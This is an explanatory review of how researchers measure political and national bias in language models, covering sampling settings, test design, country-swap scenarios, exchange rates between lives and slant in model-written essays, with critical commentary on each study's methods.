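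Comparing the runs at 0.7 and T = 0 gives weaker evidence about what caused the large differences between individual passages. Differences between passages with the same model, language and topic accounted for 87.3% of the variance at 0.7 and 86.8% at T = 0. The researchers infer that these differences come from the wording of the requests rather than from random sampling. But as the two-wording example shows, the total can stay the same while its cause changes completely. Each of the ten passages answered a different request, so the experiment can't show how much they would have varied at 0.7 if the request had been the same. Measuring that would require repeating identical requests. The researchers estimate that request effects shared by all the models explain at most 45.3% of these differences.

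Kamal and colleagues gave four small models the Political Compass Test in ten wordings, using two values each for temperature and top-k, which limits sampling to the k most likely tokens. Neither temperature nor top-k had a statistically significant effect on either score, or on the results of the 8 Values test, but wording significantly changed every model's economic score.

A comparison of only two temperatures can easily miss an effect, particularly as the statistical test counted differences between wordings as noise. The test was also for changes in the average score, which temperature can leave almost unchanged while greatly affecting how much each answer depends on the wording. These results therefore don't conflict with Debevc and colleagues' sweep.

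Temperature can matter more when a model works from documents. In *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, Salari, Amamou and colleagues (2026) gave four models access to research articles on COVID-19 treatments, some promoting drugs that health regulators had not approved. The models answered questions at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, and the researchers measured how closely the answers resembled texts from each side. The resemblance was greatest at moderate temperatures and dropped at low ones. This measures how much of the documents' language appeared in the answers, and temperature changes a model's choice of words whatever its stance. Still, a tester who studies written text shouldn't assume that results from multiple-choice questions will apply to it.

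### Simulated respondents are a different case

Many temperature experiments come from research that uses models to imitate survey respondents. These studies test whether a model playing many different people gives answers as varied as a real population's. A stance test has no human population to match, so a temperature that works well for simulation may not be right for measuring a model's default stance.

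*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) mainly measures how far real respondents are from the nearest simulated one. A value of 1 means the simulated group is as close as a second sample of people would be, and the six models scored between about 1.2 and 1.4. Changing the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5 moved a model's score by at most 0.033. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia tested nine models on Chilean policy choices and also found that changing the temperature didn't fix the mismatch with real people. At all three temperatures they tested, every model's simulated citizens had preferences with less than 7% of the variance of real people's.

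Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* that raising the temperature to get more variety also tends to pull the average answer toward the middle of an ordered scale, such as one from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They correct for this by multiplying each option's probability by a factor chosen to increase the spread while keeping the average the same. This correction makes sense when survey data show how much spread there should be, but in a stance test it would add variety that the model's own answers don't have.

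### Why the same prompt can give different answers at zero

Greedy decoding should give the same output every time, but commercial models often give different ones, partly because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can change its result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives an example. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1.

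This alone doesn't explain why the order would change from one request to the next. According to an article by Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab, which the forum post summarises and Willison (2025) quotes, the main cause is the load on the server. Providers process several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. A different batch size can change the order of the additions, which slightly changes the logits.

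Such a small change can affect the output only when two tokens are almost tied. In a multiple-choice test, it therefore mostly affects statements on which the model has little preference. In an essay, a near-tie can occur at any of several hundred tokens, and one different word can lead to a different argument. Providers may also run the same model on more than one system. In *Clash of Languages*, one model's answers at T = 0 came from two such systems, each nearly consistent on its own.

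People who run an open model themselves can avoid the problem. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode for SGLang, a program for running language models, that makes the calculation independent of the batch size. The mode slows the model by about 34% on average. It lets the tester set a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, so that even runs at higher temperatures are repeatable.

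A repeatable run is useful for checking someone else's work, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate. A hundred runs with the same prompt and seed produce the same answer each time, so they count as one observation. Testers who want to average out random variation need a different seed for each run, and they should publish all the seeds.

### What testers can control

Testers have the most control over open models they run themselves. They can set the temperature, the seed, top-k and top-p. Top-p limits sampling to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Debevc and colleagues generated written answers with the settings that the models' developers recommended.

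| Model and mode | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k | Maximum length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 64 | 4,096 |
| Qwen 3, ordinary chat | 0.7 | 0.80 | 20 | 4,096 |
| Qwen 3, thinking | 0.6 | 0.95 | 20 | 8,192 |

Temperature and top-p interact. Suppose Qwen in ordinary chat gives "agree" a probability of 73% and "disagree" 27%. A temperature of 0.7 raises "agree" to 81%. If the software then applies a top-p of 0.80, it removes "disagree", and the model agrees every time. A paper that reports only the temperature therefore leaves out information readers need.

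Commercial interfaces differ in which settings they let researchers control. *Clash of Languages* requested a temperature of 0.7 from all 11 of its models and turned reasoning off where the interface allowed it. Kumagae and Kaneko, who tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 models, left temperature, top-p and top-k at the companies' defaults "where available". They changed reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. In the main experiment they set it to "none" for OpenAI's models and "minimal" for Google's, then tried higher levels for some models. More reasoning made the simulated respondents more typical and less varied. Since reasoning effort can affect results, any test should report it.

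Reasoning also makes the probabilities of the final answer less informative. After writing several paragraphs in favour of a tax cut, a model may give "agree" a probability of 99%, but on another run it may argue against the cut and give "disagree" the same probability. Neither figure would show that the answer varies between runs. With a reasoning model, a tester therefore has to repeat the reasoning as well as the final answer. Debevc and colleagues acknowledge that their chat experiment would need more repeated answers to separate this kind of variation from the effect of the prompt.

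If an interface has no temperature setting, the tester can still repeat each question at the default temperature. The results will describe the model as the company serves it, which may be more useful than results at a temperature customers can't choose.

### Spending a fixed number of runs

Most testers can afford only a certain number of runs, and have to divide them between trying new wordings and repeating old ones. With m wordings and n runs of each, the variance of the average score is

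variance of the mean = (wording variance ÷ m) + (run variance ÷ (m × n))

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the tester's average and the average over all possible wordings and runs. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.6 points between wordings and 0.9 points between runs of the same wording, so the variances are 0.36 and 0.81. One wording run 100 times gives a variance of 0.36 + 0.0081 and a standard error of about 0.61. Twenty wordings run five times each, also 100 runs in total, give a variance of 0.018 + 0.0081 and a standard error of about 0.16.

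| Wordings | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.11 |

Repeating a single wording can't bring the standard error below 0.6, however many times the tester runs it. Motoki and colleagues' early study has this weakness, because its 100 repetitions varied the order of the questions but not the wording.

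By this formula, the best use of 100 runs is 100 wordings. In practice, someone has to write each wording and check that it keeps the meaning. If that costs as much as a runs of the model, the most efficient number of runs per wording is

n = √(a × run variance ÷ wording variance)

If each wording uses as much of the budget as ten runs, this gives √(10 × 0.81 ÷ 0.36), or about five runs per wording. The tester also needs more than one run per wording to estimate the two variances separately.

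A small pilot, such as ten wordings run five times each, is enough for a rough estimate of both variances. The variance among the five runs of a wording, averaged over the ten wordings, estimates the run variance. The variance among the ten wording averages slightly overestimates the wording variance, because each average still contains some random variation. Subtracting one fifth of the run variance corrects for this.

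The best design depends on temperature. If the total variance of 1.17 stays the same as temperature changes, as it roughly did in Debevc and colleagues' sweep, then at T = 0 all of it comes from wording, with a standard deviation of 1.08. Repeats then don't reduce the standard error, which is 0.24 for 20 wordings. Running 100 wordings once each gives a standard error of 0.11 at either temperature.

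A result for one topic usually needs more runs than an overall score. *Clash of Languages* reached a reliability of 0.40 for a single model, language and topic with ten passages. Raising that to 0.80 would take about 60 passages, each answering a different request, according to the standard formula for predicting how reliability grows with the number of measurements.

Comparing two models takes more runs than measuring one. If each model's score has a standard error of 0.16, the difference between them has a standard error of 0.23, so a gap of less than about 0.46 points could easily be due to chance. Using the same wordings for both models helps if each wording shifts their scores in the same direction. The scores of Röttger and colleagues' two models sometimes shifted in opposite directions, so a tester should calculate the difference separately for each wording and see how much it varies.

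## Asking models about countries

Questions about countries need the same checks on wording, language and sampling as questions about tax. A further problem, specific to countries, is that nobody has defined what it means for a model to be neutral between, say, France and China.

One way to measure national bias is to check whether a model treats all countries equally. Most research on bias against people assumes equal treatment is the right standard, so a model should treat two job applicants alike whatever passports they hold. But governments behave differently. If one has invaded its neighbour and another hasn't, a model can rate them equally only by ignoring the invasion. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) therefore defines national bias as the gap between what a country is actually like and how a model portrays it,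 which gives each country its own neutral point. This definition suits a model that advises diplomats, but applying it requires someone to decide what each country is actually like.

Country names also complicate measurement. The word "Russia" appears in training text alongside particular wars, leaders and stereotypes, and these associations may affect a model's answer even to a question about fishing rights.

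Testers need to distinguish favouring a country from judging its actions. A model that calls Russia's invasion of Ukraine unjustified has judged an action. It would be favouring France if it condemned an invasion by Russia but excused an identical one by France. A tester can tell the two apart by keeping the action fixed and changing which country carries it out.

### Same incident, different countries

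*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) builds a test on this principle. The test uses 79 short scenarios about incidents between two countries, covering 13 types such as border clashes, cyber attacks, trade pressure and espionage. In one scenario, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that has entered its airspace. It says the incursion was deliberate, while the aircraft's country blames a navigation error. The test has six steps.

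1. Fill in the scenario with two of eight countries: China, the United States, France, Japan, Australia, Canada, Venezuela and Indonesia. This gives 28 pairs.
2. Balance the roles, so that the country named first is the aggressor in some versions and the defender in others.
3. Ask which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably.
4. Ask each question with the countries in both orders, and read the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B".
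5. Convert the probabilities to log-odds (the natural logarithm of their ratio) and average the two orders.
6. Keep only the scenarios on which the models answer the two opposite questions coherently.

A score of zero means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in the country's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1.

Suppose a model's log-odds in favour of a country are +1.4 when the country comes first and +0.2 when it comes second. Then

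preference = (1.4 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.8

position effect = (1.4 - 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.6

The model prefers this country at odds of about 2.2 to 1, and it also tends to pick whichever country comes first. A tester who always put this country first would report log-odds of +1.4, or odds of about 4 to 1.

Swapping the roles works the same way. The next table splits the same invented scores by role, for a model that tends to favour the country whose airspace the aircraft entered.

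| Role of the country | Comes first | Comes second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its airspace | +2.4 | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| Its aircraft | +0.4 | -0.8 | -0.2 |
| Average | +1.4 | +0.2 | +0.8 |

The role effect is half the difference between +1.8 and -0.2, or 1.0. It is larger than the preference for the country and reflects a judgement about the incident. It cancels out only because the country appears in both roles equally often. If a tester had always made this country the intruder, the model would have seemed slightly against it.

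Asking opposite questions helps detect a different error. A model that favours a country should pick it as the one that acted more justifiably and avoid it as the one that acted less justifiably. If it picks the same country both times, it is responding to something other than the question, such as how familiar the name is. Bladon and Bent kept a scenario only if the answer switched between the two questions in at least 70% of the 42 combinations of model and language, which left 31 of the 79. The main results hold with a 50% threshold, which keeps 75 scenarios and doesn't change the direction of any effect.

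One model, the base version of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, failed this check completely. Its scores on the two questions had a correlation of +0.91, meaning it mostly named the same country whichever question it got, so Bladon and Bent dropped it. If they had asked only the "more justified" question, its answers could have been mistaken for a national preference.

### Before and after post-training

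Bladon and Bent tested seven families of small open models, comparing the base model in each with its post-trained chat version. Four families came from Chinese developers, two from American companies and one from Mistral in France.

The clearest result came from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. In English, its base model scored -0.15 for China, which isn't distinguishable from zero, and its chat model scored +2.91. These scores correspond to a 46% and a 95% chance of siding with China. The chat model's preference was just as strong in routine incidents as in politically charged ones such as sovereignty disputes. An instruction to answer as neutrally as possible cut the score on the "more justified" question from 3.09 to 1.37 but didn't eliminate the preference.

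In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model toward what Bladon and Bent count as the developer's side. For the three Western companies, that meant moving against China, by between 0.72 and 2.04, but not necessarily toward their home countries. In English, Mistral's chat model scored -1.46 for France. Of the Chinese families, Qwen, Baichuan and GLM moved toward China, while Yi moved slightly away. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. GLM began at -1.47 and finished close to neutral, so its shift toward China also made it more even-handed.

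Six out of seven is fairly weak evidence. If nationality had no effect, each shift would be equally likely to go either way, and a split of at least six to one in either direction would occur 12.5% of the time (p = 0.125). A test that also takes the size of each shift into account gives p = 0.032. With only seven families, these results justify testing more models but support little beyond that.

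The average for China also combines very different scores against different opponents. Qwen's chat model favoured China by more than 4 points over Japan, the United States and France, but by only 1.11 over Venezuela and 0.78 over Indonesia. Yi's chat model disfavoured China overall but favoured it over the United States. A different choice of eight countries would have produced different scores, so a claim that a model is "pro-China" should name the countries in the comparison.

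### How far to trust the scores

Low compliance makes some of these scores doubtful. Mistral's chat model put only 9% of its probability on "A" and "B" in English, and its base model put 0.04%. Among the Chinese chat models, GLM's began its replies with a line break and Yi's often began with an opening bracket, so the first token didn't contain the answer. Bladon and Bent supplied that character and read the token after it. This changed the direction of Yi's result, which had appeared to move toward China before the correction.

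Mistral's result in French has a similar weakness. Its chat model favoured France only when prompted in French, when its score rose to +0.45. Bladon and Bent treat this as an example of a developer's language bringing out a preference for the developer's country. But compliance also rose, from 9% to 60%, and French prompts may lead models to favour France whoever built them. Five of the other six chat models also had positive scores for France in French, and Google's Gemma scored higher than Mistral, at +0.57.

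The researchers also asked the chat models to write one or two sentences of reasoning before choosing. The table gives the log-odds for China in English, first without the reasoning and then after it.

| Chat model | Developer's country | Direct answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | France | -2.77 | -3.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | United States | -0.96 | -0.52 |
| Gemma 4 8B | United States | -1.01 | -4.65 |
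| Qwen 2.5 7B | China | +2.91 | +0.84 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | China | +0.17 | -0.37 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | China | -0.72 | -0.38 |
| GLM 4 9B | China | -0.10 | -2.47 |

Six of the seven scores kept their sign, and Baichuan's score was close to zero both times. The sizes of the scores changed a great deal. GLM looked neutral when it answered directly, but strongly against China when it answered after writing out its reasons.

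Qwen's final choices split almost evenly between China and its opponents, even though its log-odds still favoured China. After reasoning, the model tended to choose option B, so it defended China when China was B and Indonesia when Indonesia was B. This position effect had become larger than the preference for China, which was visible in the probabilities but mostly obscured in the written answers.

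A preference might not be unfair, even if it is measured perfectly. If a country has a record of lying about its military flights, a model has some reason to doubt that country's claim of a navigation error. Bladon and Bent tested this by replacing the real countries with invented ones, which have no record. Among eight made-up names, Qwen's chat model most favoured the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" (+0.88) and least favoured the English-sounding "Bretherland" (-1.03). Mistral's chat model put Bretherland at the top and Zhaodong well below neutral. So the sound of a name is enough to produce some preference, though a much smaller one than the real China produced. The rest could come from what the model has learned about China, fairly or unfairly.

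The paper's main conclusion is that geopolitical bias originates in post-training. The Qwen result supports this for one family, but a base model can score near zero because it is guessing, just as it can land in the centre of the political compass. Post-training might then reveal a preference that the base model already had but couldn't express in this format. Waight and colleagues made a model more favourable to China's government by training it on more state media, which is direct evidence that pretraining can matter too. Bladon and Bent accept that their test can't rule out hidden preferences in base models or show whether any company intended the shift.

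All the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading chatbots. Another language model translated the scenarios. They leave out Taiwan, Xinjiang, Hong Kong and other subjects on which Chinese developers' models probably have their strongest tendencies, because the countries involved can't be swapped.

### When tests of the same country disagree

Choi and colleagues work from real events, using 722 UN Security Council records that include resolutions, votes and meeting transcripts. They gave five tests to GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, and mid-sized models from Mistral and Qwen. The tests cover the Council's five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

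The table shows how GPT-4o mini treated three of them. In the first two rows, "worse" and "better" compare the model's ranking of the five countries with a reference ranking the researchers calculated from real votes.

| Test | China | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the more uncooperative or irresponsible of two countries | Worse on 6 of 8 Council functions | Worse on 3 of 8 | Better on 5 of 8 |
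| Rank all five by contribution or as worst actor | Worse on 7 of 7 topics | Worse on 3 of 7 | Better on 7 of 7 |
| Vote as the country on 66 failed drafts | -30 | -30 | +16 |
| Guess who vetoed a resolution | 2% of guesses | 37% | 60% |
| Write neutral headlines | Slightly negative | Slightly negative | Slightly positive |

In the voting test, a positive total means that the model cast more favourable votes than the country actually did. In the veto test, the researchers took resolutions that had passed, told the model that one of the five permanent members had vetoed them, and asked which one. In the headline test, software measured whether the model's neutral headlines were closer to headlines the model had written to show the country supporting the draft or to those showing the country opposing it.

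GPT-4o mini treated the United States well on four tests and blamed it more than any other country on the fifth. It was also inconsistent about China, ranking it worse than the reference on every topic but almost never guessing that it had cast the veto. The other three models disagreed with GPT-4o mini on the same test, and all made China vote more favourably than it actually had, with totals between +4 and about +9.

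Choi and colleagues conclude that the models generally lean against China and Russia and toward the three Western members. This describes the average fairly, but the conclusion depends on what each test treats as neutral. Their reference ranking raises a country's score for voting in favour of drafts that failed and lowers it for voting against them, with an adjustment for the country's own proposals. This puts China first on most topics. A diplomat who thought many of those drafts deserved to fail would rank the countries differently, and some of the apparent bias against China would disappear.

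The veto test departs from the researchers' own definition of bias. They count any blame as bias because nobody vetoed these resolutions. But the models are told that somebody did, so the sensible response is to guess a country that often votes against drafts. In the reference rankings, which come from real votes, Russia and the United States usually take the last two places. A model whose answers accurately reflected the voting record would blame those two most often, and the researchers would count it as biased against both.

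The voting test has the clearest standard because each answer has a real vote to compare it with. But it measures how accurately a model imitates a country's diplomats, and a model can misjudge how France votes without favouring France.

### Ratings of leaders and belief in false stories

For *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025), Chang, Weener and colleagues asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral in March 2025 to rate six leaders on four policy areas, from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). They also asked the models to rate several countries and regions.

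All four models rated Macron, Biden and Zelenskyy positively overall and Putin and Trump negatively. All but DeepSeek also rated Xi negatively. DeepSeek's rating of Xi rose further when the question was in simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China. Yet it consistently rated Macron above Xi, and it rated Taiwan and Japan highest among places.

Whether DeepSeek favours China depends on the comparison. It rated Xi and China higher than the Western models did, but it didn't rate them above Western leaders and countries. Mistral showed no home preference even by the first comparison, since it rated Macron no higher than the other models did. A headline saying that a model "favours its home country" could refer to either comparison.

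Ratings like these also can't separate a model's favour for a leader from its judgement of what the leader has done. A low score for Putin may reflect the invasion of Ukraine, and the question can't be asked about another leader with the same record. The ratings are more useful for comparing different models, or one model's answers in different languages, because the leader's record is then the same in each case.

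Chang and colleagues then tested whether favour toward a leader leads models to accept false stories. They assigned GPT-4o and DeepSeek an opinion of a leader, from 1 to 5, and asked how far the models agreed with one flattering and one damaging statement about each leader. Examples include the claims that Putin rides bears and that Xi was under house arrest during a coup. Both models agreed much more with the flattering statements when assigned a more favourable opinion. The assigned opinion had less effect on agreement with the damaging statements. GPT-4o's agreement changed little, and DeepSeek's didn't change at all for the statements about Xi and Macron.

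The researchers suggest using favourability ratings as a quick way to predict which misinformation a model will accept. The experiment doesn't establish that this works, because the prompt told the model what opinion to hold. It shows that a model playing an admirer of Putin agrees with flattering stories about him. Testing the prediction would require measuring each model's default rating and checking whether models with higher ratings accept more false stories when the prompt doesn't assign them an opinion.

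### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known claim about national bias in language models is that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which examines whether a model's choices are consistent enough to count as a system of values.

The model is given two states of the world and told to answer only "A" or "B" to show which it prefers. In the experiment on countries, each option saves some number of people from a particular country from terminal illness. Calculating the exchange rates takes four steps.

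1. Ask each comparison repeatedly in both orders, typically ten times at a temperature of 1, and record how often the model picks each option.
2. Give every option x an average utility μ(x), a number for how much the model values it, and a variance σ²(x). Choose these numbers so that they best reproduce the recorded choices under the formula P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) - μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))], where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. Equal utilities give 50%, and a distance of 1 gives 84%.
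3. Fit a curve for each country, U(N) = a × ln(N) + b, where N is the number of lives. The slope a is how much the number matters, and b sets the height of the country's curve.
4. Find the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves reach the same utility.

If two countries have the same slope, the last step reduces to

exchange rate = exp(gap between the two values of b ÷ a)

Suppose the gap is 2.3 in Japan's favour. With a slope of 1, the implied exchange rate is about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and with a slope of 2 it is about three. The rate therefore depends on the model's sensitivity to numbers as well as its ranking of the countries. If a model's choices change little when an option saves 100 people instead of 10, even a mild preference between countries produces a very high exchange rate.

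The ten-to-one figure comes from these fitted curves, so it doesn't by itself show that GPT-4o chose one Japanese life over ten American ones when offered that choice. GPT-4o also ranked Chinese lives above American ones, and Pakistani lives above both. Mazeika and colleagues point out that the model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

They have good evidence that the choices aren't random. In the largest models they tested, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. They explain the position effects as indifference. When a model always picks "A" in both orders, they count the result as 50-50, which made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices.

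### Do the rates survive a change of wording?

Soon after the paper appeared, a critic reran the experiment with the researchers' released code. With the original wording, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life at about 6.2 American ones. The critic then reworded the options so that each one explicitly saved one group and let the other die. The rate fell to about 1.7, and the value of a Nigerian life fell from 1.87 Japanese lives to 1.21. The order of the three countries stayed the same, but most of the gap between them disappeared.

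The critic's explanation is that the original question asks which piece of news is better, not whom to save. News that someone in Nigeria has recovered from malaria is plainly good, but the same news about someone in the United States also suggests that malaria may be spreading there. A model could therefore prefer the first piece of news and still value the two lives equally.

The paper's first author replied that the comparison was meant to be between states of the world, and that people die of terminal illness everywhere, so the news shouldn't imply anything else about a country. He added that describing the patients as people "who would otherwise die" had little effect on the size of the rates. His reply answers the malaria example reasonably well, but it doesn't explain why spelling out the deaths made the gap so much smaller.

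Mazeika and colleagues had run their own checks on wording, using seven languages, different phrasings, typing errors and different option labels. The utilities correlated strongly across all of these. But a correlation across many varied outcomes is a weak test of an exchange rate. The outcomes range from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and differences that large can keep the correlation high even if the small gap between two countries' curves shrinks by half.

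The answer format also matters. When other researchers let GPT-4o give a neutral answer, it consistently valued lives equally regardless of nationality. This fits what Mahajan and colleagues found when they added neutral options to choices between values. The forced choices are still informative, since a model with no lean would have split them evenly and produced rates of one to one. Most likely, GPT-4o has a weak preference that it uses to break ties, and the calculation turns this preference into a dramatic number.

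The rates can depend on how a group is labelled. A later rerun on newer models compared immigration groups instead of countries. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" more than any other group on the list and "illegal aliens" less than almost any other. Both terms describe the same people, so the difference must come from associations with the words. Associations with country names could affect the rates for countries in the same way.

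The setting may affect the ranking too. Mazeika and colleagues asked their questions after long passages of programming material and found little change. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), however, reports that the context in which a model is working changes how it ranks countries. The first test is easier to pass, because the programming material is unrelated to countries.

The first author also said that letting the models reason before answering brought the rates much closer to one to one. *Value Leakage* (2026) found something similar in experiments on other subjects, where the preferences of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 affected their answers less at higher reasoning effort. The written reasoning may not be the cause, because at a given setting Opus showed about the same bias whether or not it wrote any. But in Bladon and Bent's test, reasoning moved Gemma and GLM much further from neutral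 on China, so a rate measured without reasoning can't be assumed to hold for the same model with it.

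## Measuring slant in what models write

People ask chatbots to write something more often than they ask them to weigh lives in one country against lives in another. To measure slant in what models write, testers collect realistic writing requests and combine them with political issues. They then have the model write many texts, grade which side each text favours, and compare the grades with an outside reference such as party positions.

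### Building requests from chat logs

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) built the largest set of such requests, *IssueBench*, starting with 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chatbots.

1. They kept the English messages and removed those that clearly had nothing to do with politics or writing, such as coding questions. This left about 408,000.
2. GPT-4 picked out 32,100 messages about political issues. On a sample of 1,000, it matched human labels 94.7% of the time.
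3. Software grouped similar messages. After discarding spam and very toxic groups, the researchers named one issue for each of the 212 that remained, such as "the legalization of marijuana".
4. GPT-4 found 8,700 messages that asked for help with writing. Four graduate students replaced the issue in each one with a blank and removed any slant, but kept the spelling mistakes, so one template begins "write me a poeem about". This produced 3,916 different templates.
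5. The researchers combined every template with every issue in three forms: neutral, positive ("being a good idea") and negative ("being a bad idea"). The result was 2.49 million prompts.

They tested ten models on a sample of 1,000 templates. Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, graded each text as only positive about the issue, mostly positive, neutral, mostly negative or only negative, with refusals as a separate category.

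When the request was neutral, at least half of every model's texts received the same grade on more than 70% of the issues. For GPT-4o mini, this happened on 180 of the 212 issues. Its texts were usually neutral on 69 of these, and usually positive or usually negative on the other 111. Most people would want a consistent stance on some of the issues, such as domestic violence and the Holocaust. GPT-4o mini wrote neutrally about the ethics of abortion, but it consistently wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language and reducing carbon emissions, on which Americans disagree.

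The models mostly followed instructions to take a side. GPT-4o mini usually complied with requests for a positive text on 167 issues and for a negative text on 197, but on many of them it usually added unrequested points for the other side. Across the models, the more often a neutral request produced a wholly positive text, the less often a request for a negative text produced a wholly negative one (correlation -0.58). A user who disagrees with the model's default may therefore get a more hedged op-ed than a user who agrees with it.

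To test whether these defaults favour a party, Röttger and colleagues compared them with answers from American visitors to iSideWith, a website where people vote on political questions. Twenty of its questions matched an issue in the set. On a scale from -1 to +1, the models averaged 0.27 away from Democratic voters and 0.77 away from Republican voters. On eight issues, the models were more extreme than the voters of either party. For example, Democrats were almost evenly split on the death penalty (-0.04), but the models clearly opposed it (about -0.5). The website's visitors choose to take part, and the 20 issues may not represent American politics as a whole. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

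The ten models were also very similar to each other. They differed most on two issues in Chinese politics, where Qwen and DeepSeek wrote more favourably about China than the rest. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger have since built 36,000 similar prompts in English and Chinese, covering 60 issues from American and Chinese news.

### Six models before the Swedish election

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* adapts the IssueBench method to Sweden. It is the basis for Chalmers University of Technology's announcement that five of six models stay near the middle of Swedish politics, with Grok the exception. The researchers took 97 proposals from Swedish voting-advice questionnaires and added ten of their own. They translated 77 of the IssueBench templates and again used three forms of each request, for a total of 148,302 requests across the six models. Each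 model answered each request once, at temperature zero, in July and August 2026.

Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the texts on the same five steps, which count from +2 (only for the proposal) to -2 (only against it). The score for an issue is the average, leaving out refusals. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts only for the proposal, 1 mostly for it, 25 neutral ones, 17 mostly against and 20 only against, and it refused three times:

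score = (2 × 11 + 1 - 17 - 2 × 20) ÷ 74 = -0.46

Half of Grok's texts clearly opposed the proposal or rejected it entirely, and a sixth supported it, though its score suggests only mild opposition. Their stance depended on the kind of text the user asked for.

The table shows how many of the 107 issues had a majority grade when the request was neutral.

| Model | Only for | Mostly for | Neutral | No majority |
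|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 0 | 31 | 55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 0 | 11 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 0 | 43 | 37 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 0 | 22 | 54 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 2 | 5 | 77 | 23 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 0 | 9 | 48 |

No model wrote mainly against any proposal, even though the list includes both "Lower taxes" and "The rich should pay more tax". This is probably because of how the neutral requests were worded. The paper's example, "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", already asks for one side, so a model that writes 77 texts in favour of the euro may just be doing what the user asked.

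The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, although few Swedish voters would support both. Grok scored -0.46 on the first and +1.92 on the second. This made it more conservative than the others on both, since a conservative would tend to oppose the first proposal and support the second.

The evidence that Grok differs from the other models is therefore much stronger than the evidence about where any model stands politically. All six models received the same requests, so slanted wording can't easily explain why Grok's texts were more conservative. Grok's texts were also more supportive of deporting dual citizens (+1.55, against an average of +0.68 for the others), banning burqas in public (+1.36 against +0.54) and life sentences for teenagers (+1.07 against +0.36).

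### What "near the middle" means

The researchers compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties by averaging the gap between a model's score and a party's position (-2, -1, +1 or +2) over the 97 questionnaire proposals. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, at distances of 1.45 to 1.52. But the differences between parties were small. Claude's distances ranged from 1.48 for the Social Democrats to 1.79 for the Christian Democrats, and Grok was almost equally close to the Social Democrats and the conservative Moderates. After a correction for the number of comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another.

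This supports the conclusion that the study found no clear party preference, but it is weaker evidence that the models share the views of the political centre, because the distance also depends on how strongly a party answers. A model that writes a neutral text on every issue will be 1 point from a party that always answers "agree" or "disagree", and 2 points from a party that always answers "completely agree" or "completely disagree". The first party looks closer although the model favours neither. This matters most for GPT, whose texts were mostly neutral.

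Grok isn't far from the middle by party distance either. It differs from the other models on particular issues such as migration and crime, and averaging over 97 proposals hides most of that difference. Comparing models issue by issue is more informative, and Chen and colleagues could do the same with their parliamentary motions.

Some grades may be too one-sided because the texts were cut off. The researchers limited the visible text to 1,024 tokens and kept texts that reached the limit. An essay with its counterarguments in the last paragraphs could lose them and be graded "only for". DeepSeek also lost 7% of its texts because of the limit, and nearly all of these came back blank after using up the allowance.

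### Templates that push the answer

*Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) tested how much the templates themselves contribute by comparing them with prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in imitation of real ones. The prompts covered three policy issues and three international conflicts, and included requests for writing, for information and for the model's opinion. Three people ranked sets of prompts by how likely it was that a real user had typed them. They ranked the model-written prompts about level with real ones (average ranks of 1.26 and 1.25) and the templates behind both (1.53).

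The two methods gave very different results for the same model. The table shows some of GPT 5.4 mini's scores on neutral requests, on a scale from -2 to +2.

| Issue and request | Positive scores favour | Templates | Model-written prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change, information | Less urgent action | -1.63 | -0.39 |
| Climate change, writing | Less urgent action | -1.56 | -0.06 |
| Immigration, writing | More restriction | -0.46 | 0.00 |
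| Russia and Ukraine, opinion | Ukraine | +1.16 | +0.26 |
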